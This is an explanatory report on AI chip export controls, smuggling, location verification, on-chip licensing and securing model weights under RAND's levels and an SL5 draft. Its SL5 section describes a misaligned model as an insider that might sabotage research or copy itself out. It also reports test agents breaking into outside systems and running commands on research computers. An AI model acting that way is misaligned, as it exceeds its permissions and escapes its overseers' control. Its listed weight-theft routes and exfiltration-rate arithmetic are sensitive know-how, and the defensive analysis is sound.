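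The equipment controls have a large gap. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, an investor's commentary by Heffernan, reports that ASML sends no EUV machines to China but still sells some older deep-ultraviolet ones there, and that it expects China to provide about 20% of its 2026 sales. SMIC, China's leading foundry, uses such machines to print fine circuits in several passes, which works but is slower than EUV and produces more faults. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5-nanometre-class process with this method before the end of the decade.

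Controls on foundry services depend on the foundry knowing whose chip it is making. TSMC made Huawei's AI chips until US rules stopped it in 2020. In October 2024, the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die that TSMC had manufactured. TSMC alerted the US government and suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. The US government put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025.

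Huawei had a large stock of parts by the time anyone noticed. The online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* puts it at enough for 1.1 million Ascend 910C chips, each of which uses two logic dies. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that much of Huawei's production still drew on dies from TSMC. The stockpile kept production going for about two years after the supply stopped, and Epoch AI assumes it will run out in 2026.

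A foundry receives the complete layout of a chip, so it can see that it is making a large AI processor, but the layout does not show who will end up with the chip. The US Commerce Department's foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025 therefore requires a manufacturer to presume that any logic chip at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a controlled AI chip. The manufacturer can set the presumption aside if the designer is on an approved or authorised list, or if a trusted packager confirms that the finished part has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

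The packager's role closes a loophole in which a designer orders small dies that look harmless and has them joined later. SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. At that density, a 400-square-millimetre die of the kind in Huawei's newest accelerator could hold up to 45 billion transistors, and each accelerator has two such dies. Counting the transistors in the finished package would catch a similar design made at TSMC. A front company that had won a place on an approved list would be harder to catch.

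Akimitsu draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who distinguish between denying others access to a chokepoint in a network and gathering information about what passes through it. Due diligence is a way of gathering information, and it works only at foundries that care about American law. SMIC already makes chips for Huawei and has no reason to report them.

### Whether denial has worked

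Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output. Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's range. The controls almost certainly explain much of the gap, since without them Huawei could have kept buying from TSMC, as Nvidia does.

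Huawei's chip output is limited more by memory than by logic dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But China has only begun to make high-bandwidth memory in quantity. Epoch estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and another 750,000 will use a slower substitute. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The memory controls therefore now seem to matter most. They came two years after the rest, and would have constrained Huawei sooner if it had not had time to stockpile.

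The Horinger data centre, one of China's largest AI sites, probably owes much of its capacity to foreign parts. Most of its accelerators are 910Cs, the model in which a teardown found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. In November 2026 Epoch AI put the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that this is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Horinger has plenty of electricity but gets less computing from it than a site using Nvidia's latest chips, which are about 2.5 times as efficient.

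On 1 December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips and said the system was already carrying large-scale user traffic, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* reports that, with prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 205 on an unnamed competing chip. It also reports that each Ascend earned about 37% as much per hour as the competing chip.

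These findings are consistent because training and serving place different demands on a chip. Generating an answer depends heavily on how fast the chip can read its memory, and the Ascend 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's GB200. It has only 17% of the GB200's raw arithmetic performance, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Training needs more arithmetic, so the chip is much less useful for it. DeepSeek has shown that Huawei's chips can run a commercial service, but not that China has enough of them. In April 2026, The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* described the country's largest internet companies competing for a tight supply.

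Training on Chinese chips is possible too. Huawei says it trained a 505-billion-parameter model entirely on Ascend 910Bs, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. This estimate is more awkward for supporters of denial than Huawei's claim. The institute gives distillation as one of the main reasons the gap is so small.

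The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes a strong case for keeping the controls but overstates it. It says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch's figures, a hundredfold increase on 2026 would give Huawei nearly four times what Nvidia ships this year. The case is still strong without this claim, because nobody expects Huawei to grow nearly that fast.

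Critics reply that the controls have given Huawei a protected home market, and the rush to buy its Ascend chips supports this argument. But Beijing has also blocked imports of Nvidia's H20 and told state-funded data centres to buy Chinese chips, so some of that protection would exist without the controls. On balance, restricting chip fabrication has worked well at limiting how many AI chips China can make, but rather poorly at keeping its models far behind. A government that mainly wants to keep Chinese models far behind will need other tools.

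### Theft of process secrets

If a country cannot buy the machines, it can try to get more out of the ones it has, which makes a leading foundry's know-how very valuable. The number to improve is yield, the share of dies that work. A standard simple model is

Y = e^(−AD),

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of serious defects per unit of area. Heffernan relays an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that SMIC's yield at 7 nanometres is 26%, against 90% at TSMC. If both figures refer to a die of 4 square centimetres, SMIC has about 0.34 defects per square centimetre and TSMC about 0.03. On the same assumption, a die of 6.65 square centimetres, the size Huawei used in the 910C, would work only about 11% of the time at SMIC. That helps explain why Huawei switched to smaller dies.

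If SMIC matched TSMC's yield, it would get more than three times as many working dies from each wafer without importing any new machines. Huawei would still need memory for those dies. No single stolen file would be enough to match TSMC's yield, because engineers tune each step of a process to particular machines over years. Hiring experienced people may transfer more knowledge than copying documents. TSMC has already accused SMIC of taking its trade secrets, and the two companies settled in 2005 and 2009.

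The best-known recent case involved a Japanese toolmaker, not China. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people under the National Security Act with taking secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process. One had left TSMC for the toolmaker, Tokyo Electron, and prosecutors said the aim was to improve its etching machines and win more of TSMC's orders. TSMC found the leak through its own monitoring. Reports at the time described an employee photographing a screen, which monitoring only for files leaving the network would miss. Foundries can limit how much of a process each engineer sees, log who opens which documents and ban phones near sensitive screens, but they have to share some details with toolmakers to get the machines working.

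Building fabs abroad adds to this problem. About 87% of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis. For each overseas fab, the company has to teach its process to a new workforce under another country's laws.

### Tampering with designs and chips

An attacker could alter a chip's design files before manufacture, change the mask that carries the circuit pattern, or swap parts during packaging. There is no publicly confirmed case of a foundry sabotaging an AI accelerator. But suspicion alone was enough for Chinese regulators to summon Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any backdoors into the chip.

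In 2016, a team at the University of Michigan showed how small such an alteration can be by building a test processor with a hidden circuit about the size of a single logic gate. The circuit collected a little charge each time a nearby wire switched, and after enough rapid switching it gave the attacker's program full control of the processor. Ordinary factory tests would almost certainly never trigger it.

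Inspectors can look for such changes in the finished chip. In 2023, researchers from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy stripped chips down, photographed them with an electron microscope and compared the images with the design files. They found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. However, the method destroys the chip, and they tested it only on chips with features of 28 to 90 nanometres. A modern accelerator is far denser, with tens of billions of transistors to check.

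The number of chips an inspector must destroy depends on where the tampering happened. The dies in AI accelerators are often so large that a mask holds only one. A change to such a mask alters every die, so one specimen is enough. If only a fraction f of the chips are bad and the inspector examines n at random, the chance of picking at least one bad chip is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If someone has swapped 1% of the parts after manufacture, the inspector needs about 300 specimens for a 95% chance of including a bad one, which is affordable for a purchase worth billions of dollars. Random sampling is very unlikely to find ten swapped chips bound for one particular customer.

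Buyers can also test chips without destroying them, by comparing their power use and timing with those of a trusted specimen. Small changes may fall within the normal variation between chips, and a trusted specimen is hard to get when every chip comes from the same factory. If there is a second foundry, a developer can run the same calculation on accelerators from both and investigate when the answers differ. The comparison has to allow for small rounding differences, and it would miss a circuit that leaks data without changing the results.

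## Tracking and restricting chips after they leave the factory

Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell the servers to data centres and cloud companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. An export control on finished chips therefore depends on what happens several sales after the chips leave their designer.

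### How chips reach barred buyers

Chip smuggling usually begins with a legal import. A distributor or shell company in Malaysia or another third country buys the accelerators, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, as Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Some shipments contain only a handful of GPUs, while others contain 10,000 and go straight into a data centre.

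Prosecutors have begun to bring cases. In 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. That November, the US Justice Department brought an indictment over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026, it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

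Nobody has a firm count of smuggled chips. A Financial Times investigation, which Transformer cites, found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached China in three months. At roughly $40,000 each, that is about 25,000 accelerators, or fewer if the buyers paid a premium. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

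The scale of smuggling should be judged against the number of chips a frontier developer uses, not market share. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that frontier developers typically train on more than 100,000 H100s. On the central estimate, a year of smuggling could equip one developer at that scale, if all the chips went to the same place. Even the higher estimates are small next to the millions of accelerators that Nvidia ships each year, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a view that diversion is fairly insignificant.

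The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre operator that bought Nvidia chips, has changed American politics. Nvidia's general counsel put the company on a no-sale list in June 2025, after some attempts to inspect shipments failed. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. In 2025, he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

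According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang blamed "our customers' customers' customer" and denied that Nvidia had broken export law. He also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, as is the Justice Department. In a statement reproduced in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that Megaspeed's chips had turned up in data centres in China. What Nvidia knew is still disputed, but the company, the world's largest in AI chips, could not say with confidence where its products had gone.

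### The sales rules in December 2026

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which set a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and controlled the weights of the most capable models. The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule but did not formally rescind it until 19 November 2026. The rescinding regulation introduced narrower controls, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

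Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries the US government considers likely transit points for smuggling. Sales to companies headquartered in the US are exempt as long as they are reported. Exports to the United Arab Emirates fall under a separate licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies. The regulation also restricts Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres and narrows the ways a foundry can show that a customer's chip falls outside the controls.

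Licensing lets officials examine a buyer before the chips leave, when a shell company is easiest to stop. It also burdens honest firms. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia, complained that customers who had already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Smugglers can also move to a sixth country. The regulation lets officials add destinations, though presumably only after smugglers have begun to use them.

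Direct sales to China follow a separate policy. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 there in return for a 25% fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January. Officials now decide case by case whether to license sales of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

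TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A B200's TPP is about 36,000, and the chip remains effectively barred.

An exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that total shipments of a chip model to China stay within 50% of total shipments of that model to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory tests samples from each batch, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The cap is based on total shipments, so it does not shrink when American buyers move to newer models.

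The policy currently allows more chip sales than companies are making. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia said in November 2026 it had stopped selling licensed H200s.

Congress may soon tighten the rules. House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence authorisation bill, and the last committee chairman who had to approve this did so on the day of Huang's hearing.

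- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The Match Act would restrict chipmaking tools further. Negotiators have softened its ban on servicing machines already in China into a requirement for permission.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March would also make manufacturers report credible signs of diversion.

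None of these measures was law as of 5 December, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century. Nvidia's lobbying had helped to remove a related measure from the previous year's bill.

### Checking where a chip is

The most practical way to track a chip uses the speed of light. Recent accelerators hold a secret cryptographic key, which lets them prove their identity. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the landmark times the exchange. Since the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the signed reply in advance.

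If t is the round-trip time, p the time the chip takes to sign and v the speed of the signal, then the chip's distance d from the landmark satisfies

d ≤ v × (t − p) / 2.

Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. If the landmark subtracts no time for signing, the signal had 5 milliseconds to travel each way. In that time, light travels 1,500 km in a vacuum and 1,000 km in optical fibre, where it is about a third slower.

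The 1,500 km figure is safer to use against smugglers. Microwave links through the air carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, so a determined smuggler could use them to respond from beyond the fibre limit. Subtracting much time for signing is also unwise, because someone might find a way to make the chip sign faster.

The limit works well in parts of Southeast Asia. Many Malaysian data centres are in Johor, just across the water from Singapore, while Hainan, the nearest part of mainland China's territory, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. A chip that replies to a Singapore landmark within 10 milliseconds therefore can't be in China. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds, even if an accomplice in Johor relayed the messages. The limit is harder to apply in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A chip would have to reply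 to a landmark there within about one millisecond to rule out China.

Low cost is a large part of the appeal of using landmarks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years.

A slow reply, however, is weak evidence that a chip has been moved, because indirect internet routes and congestion mean that a chip only 500 km away may sometimes take 30 milliseconds to respond. A fast reply can show that a chip is nearby, but a thief who extracts its secret key could put the key in an ordinary computer in Johor and let that computer answer while the accelerator runs in China. The check also doesn't reveal who is using the chip or for what purpose, so an accelerator in Malaysia can pass even when a Chinese company is renting it.

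The biggest practical difficulty with location checks is determining why a chip has stopped responding. A smuggler can disconnect it, but chips also stop responding when they break or when a secure facility keeps them off the internet. Suppose 5,000 of a company's 100,000 accelerators stop responding in a year, and smugglers have taken 500 of those. Inspectors could choose 30 of the unresponsive chips at random by serial number and ask the owner to produce them. The chance that at least one would be missing is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Location checks therefore still require inspections, but they greatly reduce the inspectors' work.

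Nvidia has begun to adopt a version of this. On 30 November 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, which is under 2% of Nvidia's expected shipments this year alone.

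TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and no exact method for checking locations. The software runs on the customer's own servers, so a dishonest customer can switch it off. The requirement applies to neoclouds, but the shell companies in the smuggling cases were mostly resellers. Even so, the announcement weakens the industry's earlier argument that tracking might be technically infeasible.

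### Registries, meters and licences

Location checks are one of twenty hardware-level mechanisms that Samar Ansari of the University of Chester assesses in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Ansari rates each mechanism "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Ansari based each rating on the most advanced public evidence and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

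| Mechanism | What it would do | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trade-data analysis | Find suspicious flows in customs records | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection | Check chips and sites in person | Currently deployable |
| Location checks by software | Limit how far a chip can be from a known server | Near-term |
| Chip registry | Record each chip from factory to destruction | Near-term |
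| On-chip metering | Count the calculations a chip performs | Requires R&D |
| Hardware off-switch or licence | Stop a chip that lacks current permission | Requires R&D |
| Flexible guarantee processor | Check or enforce rules about how a chip is used | Requires R&D |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Prevent a run until all of them sign | Speculative |

A registry is perhaps the most useful of these measures. Each accelerator would get an ID at the factory, and its owners would report when they sold, moved or scrapped it. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen plants made chips more advanced than 14 nanometres as of 2023, so registration could begin at a small number of sites. Investigators could have used a registry to find which Malaysian company last held a chip that turned up in Shenzhen, but they could not have learned from it that the chip had left unless someone had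 checked.

Metering counts the work a chip does. The H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. A stronger design by James Petrie, which Ansari describes, scatters thousands of security blocks across the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few for a block that must also resist electrical attacks.

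Offline licensing uses the meter to limit how much computation a chip can do. The chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to a licensing authority. The authority sends back a signed licence containing that number and an allowance of computation. The chip checks the signature against a key built into its circuits, then counts the allowance down as it works. An owner can't reuse an old licence because the random number would not match. The owner can carry the licence in on a memory stick, so the chip doesn't need a live connection.

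When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down. RAND has described a version that would cut the chip to 1% of its normal performance. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, so a 30-day allowance at that speed would be about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. A smuggler who stole a chip with that allowance would get about one-sixtieth of a five-year working life, which would make most smuggling unprofitable. A location check, by contrast, only helps to reveal that a chip is missing.

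The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A second processor would share a sealed enclosure with the accelerator and monitor every instruction and piece of data that goes in or out. It could confirm how much computation a training run used, or that a particular operation never took place, without revealing the model. If someone broke the seal, the device would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible but say that early versions may have to compromise on security.

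Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. Counting from April 2026, when the paper appeared, the chips would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Accelerators already in use would never have the mechanisms, although most would be obsolete by then.

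### Does on-chip control create a new weakness?

Critics including Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst, argue that a mandatory control inside every chip would create a security hole in every data centre that uses the chips. Nvidia has made a similar argument against "kill switches". If an American official can stop an accelerator in Malaysia, so can anyone who steals the official's key. Chips normally fail one at a time, but a stolen key might stop millions on the same day, including those that run hospitals' software or the US military's models.

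Experience with telephone networks supports the critics. US law requires phone companies to design their networks so that police can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024, US officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several of these companies and copied information about such wiretaps.

The literature on hardware-enabled mechanisms contains several replies to this objection. O'Gara and colleagues present location verification as a cheap way for owners to prove that they still have their chips. A chip that only signs a random number gives the other side no power to stop it or read its data. This reply seems right. As its sponsors describe it, the Chip Security Act would require tracking but not an off-switch, so the objection has much less force against the bill than against licensing. It still has some force because any extra code that answers outside messages can contain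 a flaw, and a list of every accelerator's location would be worth stealing.

Location reporting has a political drawback, because buyers know that a government that starts with reporting may later ask for control. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest that reliable location reports could make it possible to deactivate smuggled chips in barred countries. China complained about backdoors in the H20 when the Chip Security Act was only a proposal.

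The weakness partly exists already, as supporters of on-chip control can point out. An H100 has keys fused into it at manufacture and accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so someone who stole Nvidia's signing key could already do a great deal of harm. But owners decide when to install new firmware and can refuse a suspicious update, a choice they would not have with a chip that stops unless someone renews its licence.

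Offline licensing better addresses the fear of a sudden shutdown because the authority sends no "stop" command. A chip with a 90-day allowance that its owner tops up every 30 days always has at least 60 days left. If hackers disabled the licensing authority, it would have two months to recover before any data centre's chips stopped working. However, a smuggler who took a freshly renewed chip could use it for up to 90 days.

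Petrie and colleagues, whose work Ansari describes, would also spread the authority among several governments, with approval from either a majority or all of them. Suppose there are five authorities and each independently has a 1% chance of being unavailable when licences expire. A single authority would leave the chips without a licence 1% of the time. If any three of the five can renew a licence, the figure falls to about 0.001%. If all five must sign, it rises to 4.9%. Requiring all five signatures makes a licence harder to forge, since a thief needs five keys, but it makes the sabotage that critics fear much easier, because any one government can shut down everyone else's data centres by refusing to sign.

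The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the authorities fail independently. Five authorities that run the same software could all be compromised by the same attack. A flaw in the chip's security circuits would be worse, because nobody can patch a circuit after manufacture. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's protected area for sensitive computation, even though Intel had strong commercial reasons to make it secure.

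Ansari defends the locks mainly by arguing that they don't have to be perfect. Commercial cheats would mostly tamper with firmware, which existing protections can largely prevent if engineers apply them properly. A state laboratory could open a chip and edit its circuits with a beam of ions, but only one chip at a time. If ten laboratories each unlocked one chip a day (an invented rate), they would take nearly three years to unlock a shipment of 10,000. The locks are meant to be tamper-evident, so that inspectors can see when someone has interfered with a chip.

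This defence works against smugglers, who need thousands of chips unlocked, but not against sabotage, where one shared flaw may be enough. The evidence so far supports requiring location checks and registries now, but not compulsory off-switches. Licensing might become acceptable for exports to risky destinations, with long allowances and majority approval, once outside experts have spent years trying to break it. Licensing chips in domestic hospitals and power companies would bring little benefit.

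### What a treaty would need

An arms-control treaty on AI would require much more from chip monitoring than export controls do. Haydn Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, which Ansari summarises, is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and would operate alongside an international AI agency. It would require governments to account for advanced chips roughly as they do for uranium. Ramiah and colleagues' "Global Compute Pause Button" would add a global register, offline licences and limits that halt a chip after a set number of operations.

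Yonadav Shavit's approach focuses on checking how the chips have been used. Firmware would regularly save a snapshot of the model being trained and record a short digital fingerprint of it. Inspectors would collect these records from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that its declared training run could have produced them.

This requires checking only a random sample of records. As with the search for tampered chips, a sample of about 300 would very probably include at least one record from a secret run that used 1% of a country's registered chips. However, the scheme depends on the registry being complete, because the sample can't include unregistered chips. The protocol for comparing records with a declared run also still needs research.

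Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least mature. Until they exist, a treaty would have to rely on inspectors, electricity records and satellite or infrared images to find large data centres. These methods cannot easily distinguish a training run from a weather simulation, and they would be less effective if developers spread training across many small sites. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, although it is unclear whether this could work for the largest models.

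A treaty that included China would also have to cover Chinese chips. A register that began at TSMC would miss the chips that SMIC makes for Huawei, so inspectors would need access to both companies' factories. The Chinese government would be very unlikely to accept locks that only the US government could open, and each side would want to examine the other's security circuits for backdoors. Petrie and colleagues concede that fully automatic checking on the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because governments would see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

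## Protecting model weights inside large clusters

Export controls can stop a rival from training a frontier model, but a rival that copies the finished weights doesn't have to train one. RAND's report on securing model weights (2024) put the cost of running a leading model of the time at under half a cent per thousand tokens. By comparison, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

The best place to steal weights is often a research cluster, where a developer trains and studies models before release. It may hold a model that nobody outside the company has seen, along with the code and experimental results behind it. Few outsiders depend on it, however. If a research cluster shut down for a week, the developer would lose a week's work, but a hospital using the company's released model would not be affected.

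The difference may grow. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues argues that as models begin to automate AI research, more of their economic value will come from use inside the developer and less from serving customers. That is a forecast, and developers still need revenue from customers to pay for their clusters. But a state that wants to catch up would already prefer next year's model to this year's.

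Research secrets are harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal the techniques that make models better. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to reveal one. The main remedy it proposes is compartmentalisation, so that few people know more of a secret than their work requires. According to the full RAND report, most frontier developers might already be taking the simpler measures. The strictest measures restrict travel, remote work and communication, which would slow the research they protect. Strict protection suits weights better because they are very large and few people need to read them directly.

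### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for its 2024 report, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- stealing passwords and other credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for instance by finding a less protected copy
- attacks specific to AI, including copying a model through its answers
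- eavesdropping, or reaching into isolated networks
- physical entry, from a planted device to a military takeover
- compromising suppliers
- recruiting, bribing or blackmailing staff.

Some of these are cheap. A USB cable that costs $180 can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

The experts scored how feasible each attack would be for five groups of attackers, and RAND then matched a security level to each group. Eight of the attacks are probably feasible only for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them.

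| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
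| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters |

Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each layer, they would have a 25% chance of getting through them all at SL3, 6% at SL4 and 0.4% at SL5. The layers have to be independent because, if one administrator held the passwords to all eight, an attacker would only have to recruit that administrator.

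RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

### What the SL5 draft is designed to stop

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Its March 2026 draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip features. The draft is written as additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which many organisations already use.

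The draft assumes attackers comparable to 1,000 people with years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion, and expertise years ahead of public knowledge. These attackers may want to steal weights or research code, sabotage research, or corrupt the data that goes into a model. The draft leaves each developer to decide which of its models are capable enough to need this protection.

The draft also treats a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a kind of insider. Such a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself elsewhere. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems and ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers. Many defences against spies would also work against a model, but the draft contains no measures designed specifically for this threat.

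### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

The SL5 network has no connection to the internet. It can span several sites, but data sent between them must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic.

The weight enclaves inside this network contain the only machines that can read the protected weights. Training, fine-tuning and running the model all happen there. An enclave runs only code that the developer has tested and signed, so nobody can type in new code and run it immediately. That would make ordinary research very slow, so the draft lets experiments run elsewhere on the isolated network. For example, a model inside the enclave might write the code for an experiment, and a confined machine outside would run it without access to the weights.

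Each enclave is confined to a single facility and is not allowed to connect directly to another. This seriously constrains developers that want to train one model across several sites, which would normally exchange results constantly. The draft suggests, as a speculative option, that couriers could carry encrypted drives between enclaves once a day. It leaves open whether any long-distance link can be safe against a state, and invites evidence that might justify relaxing the rule.

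### How long a theft would take

The draft's most distinctive defence is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. If the weights take up W bytes and the limit is C bytes per second, copying them out takes at least

T = W / C.

The draft sets no figure for C, which would depend on the model's size and on how long the developer wants a theft to take. For a model with two terabytes of weights, and at about 4 bytes of text per token, the choice looks like this:

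| Outbound limit | Tokens per second it allows | Time to copy the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 gigabits per second | about 3 billion | under 3 minutes |
| 4 megabytes per second | 1 million | about 6 days |
| 1 megabyte per second | 250,000 | 23 days |
| 63 kilobytes per second | about 16,000 | 1 year |

A public service that produces a million tokens a second needs an outbound limit of at least 4 megabytes per second (second row), so a thief who took over the whole connection could copy out the weights in under a week. If the service also made images or video, it would need a much higher limit. A research cluster sends out far less data, so its operator can set a limit that makes theft take months.

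Splitting the service among ten sites would not help much. Each site would need only a tenth of the bandwidth but would still hold a copy of the weights. A thief with access to all ten sites could take a different tenth of the weights from each and still finish in six days.

The thief can also shrink the weights first. Developers often store models with fewer bits per weight, which lowers their quality somewhat. Going from 16 bits to 4 would reduce the weights from two terabytes to half a terabyte, and the time in the table from 23 days to about six. A developer should therefore base the limit on the smallest copy worth stealing.

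A thief who uses the whole connection blocks legitimate traffic, which somebody would soon notice. Stealing the full two terabytes of model weights using only 5% of a 4-megabyte-per-second connection would take about 116 days. Traffic monitoring helps because it forces a careful thief to go slowly.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Judging by the arithmetic, each side may be right about a different kind of cluster. The draft relies on the weights being much larger than the output that has to leave the cluster, and calls for other controls where they are not.

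That assumption could stop holding even for research clusters, because thousands of AI agents writing code for experiments outside the enclave might easily exceed 16,000 tokens a second. The draft proposes doing more of the work inside the enclave. For instance, the enclave could discard a model's intermediate reasoning and send out only its conclusions, or send out a short plan that a weaker model outside turns into code.

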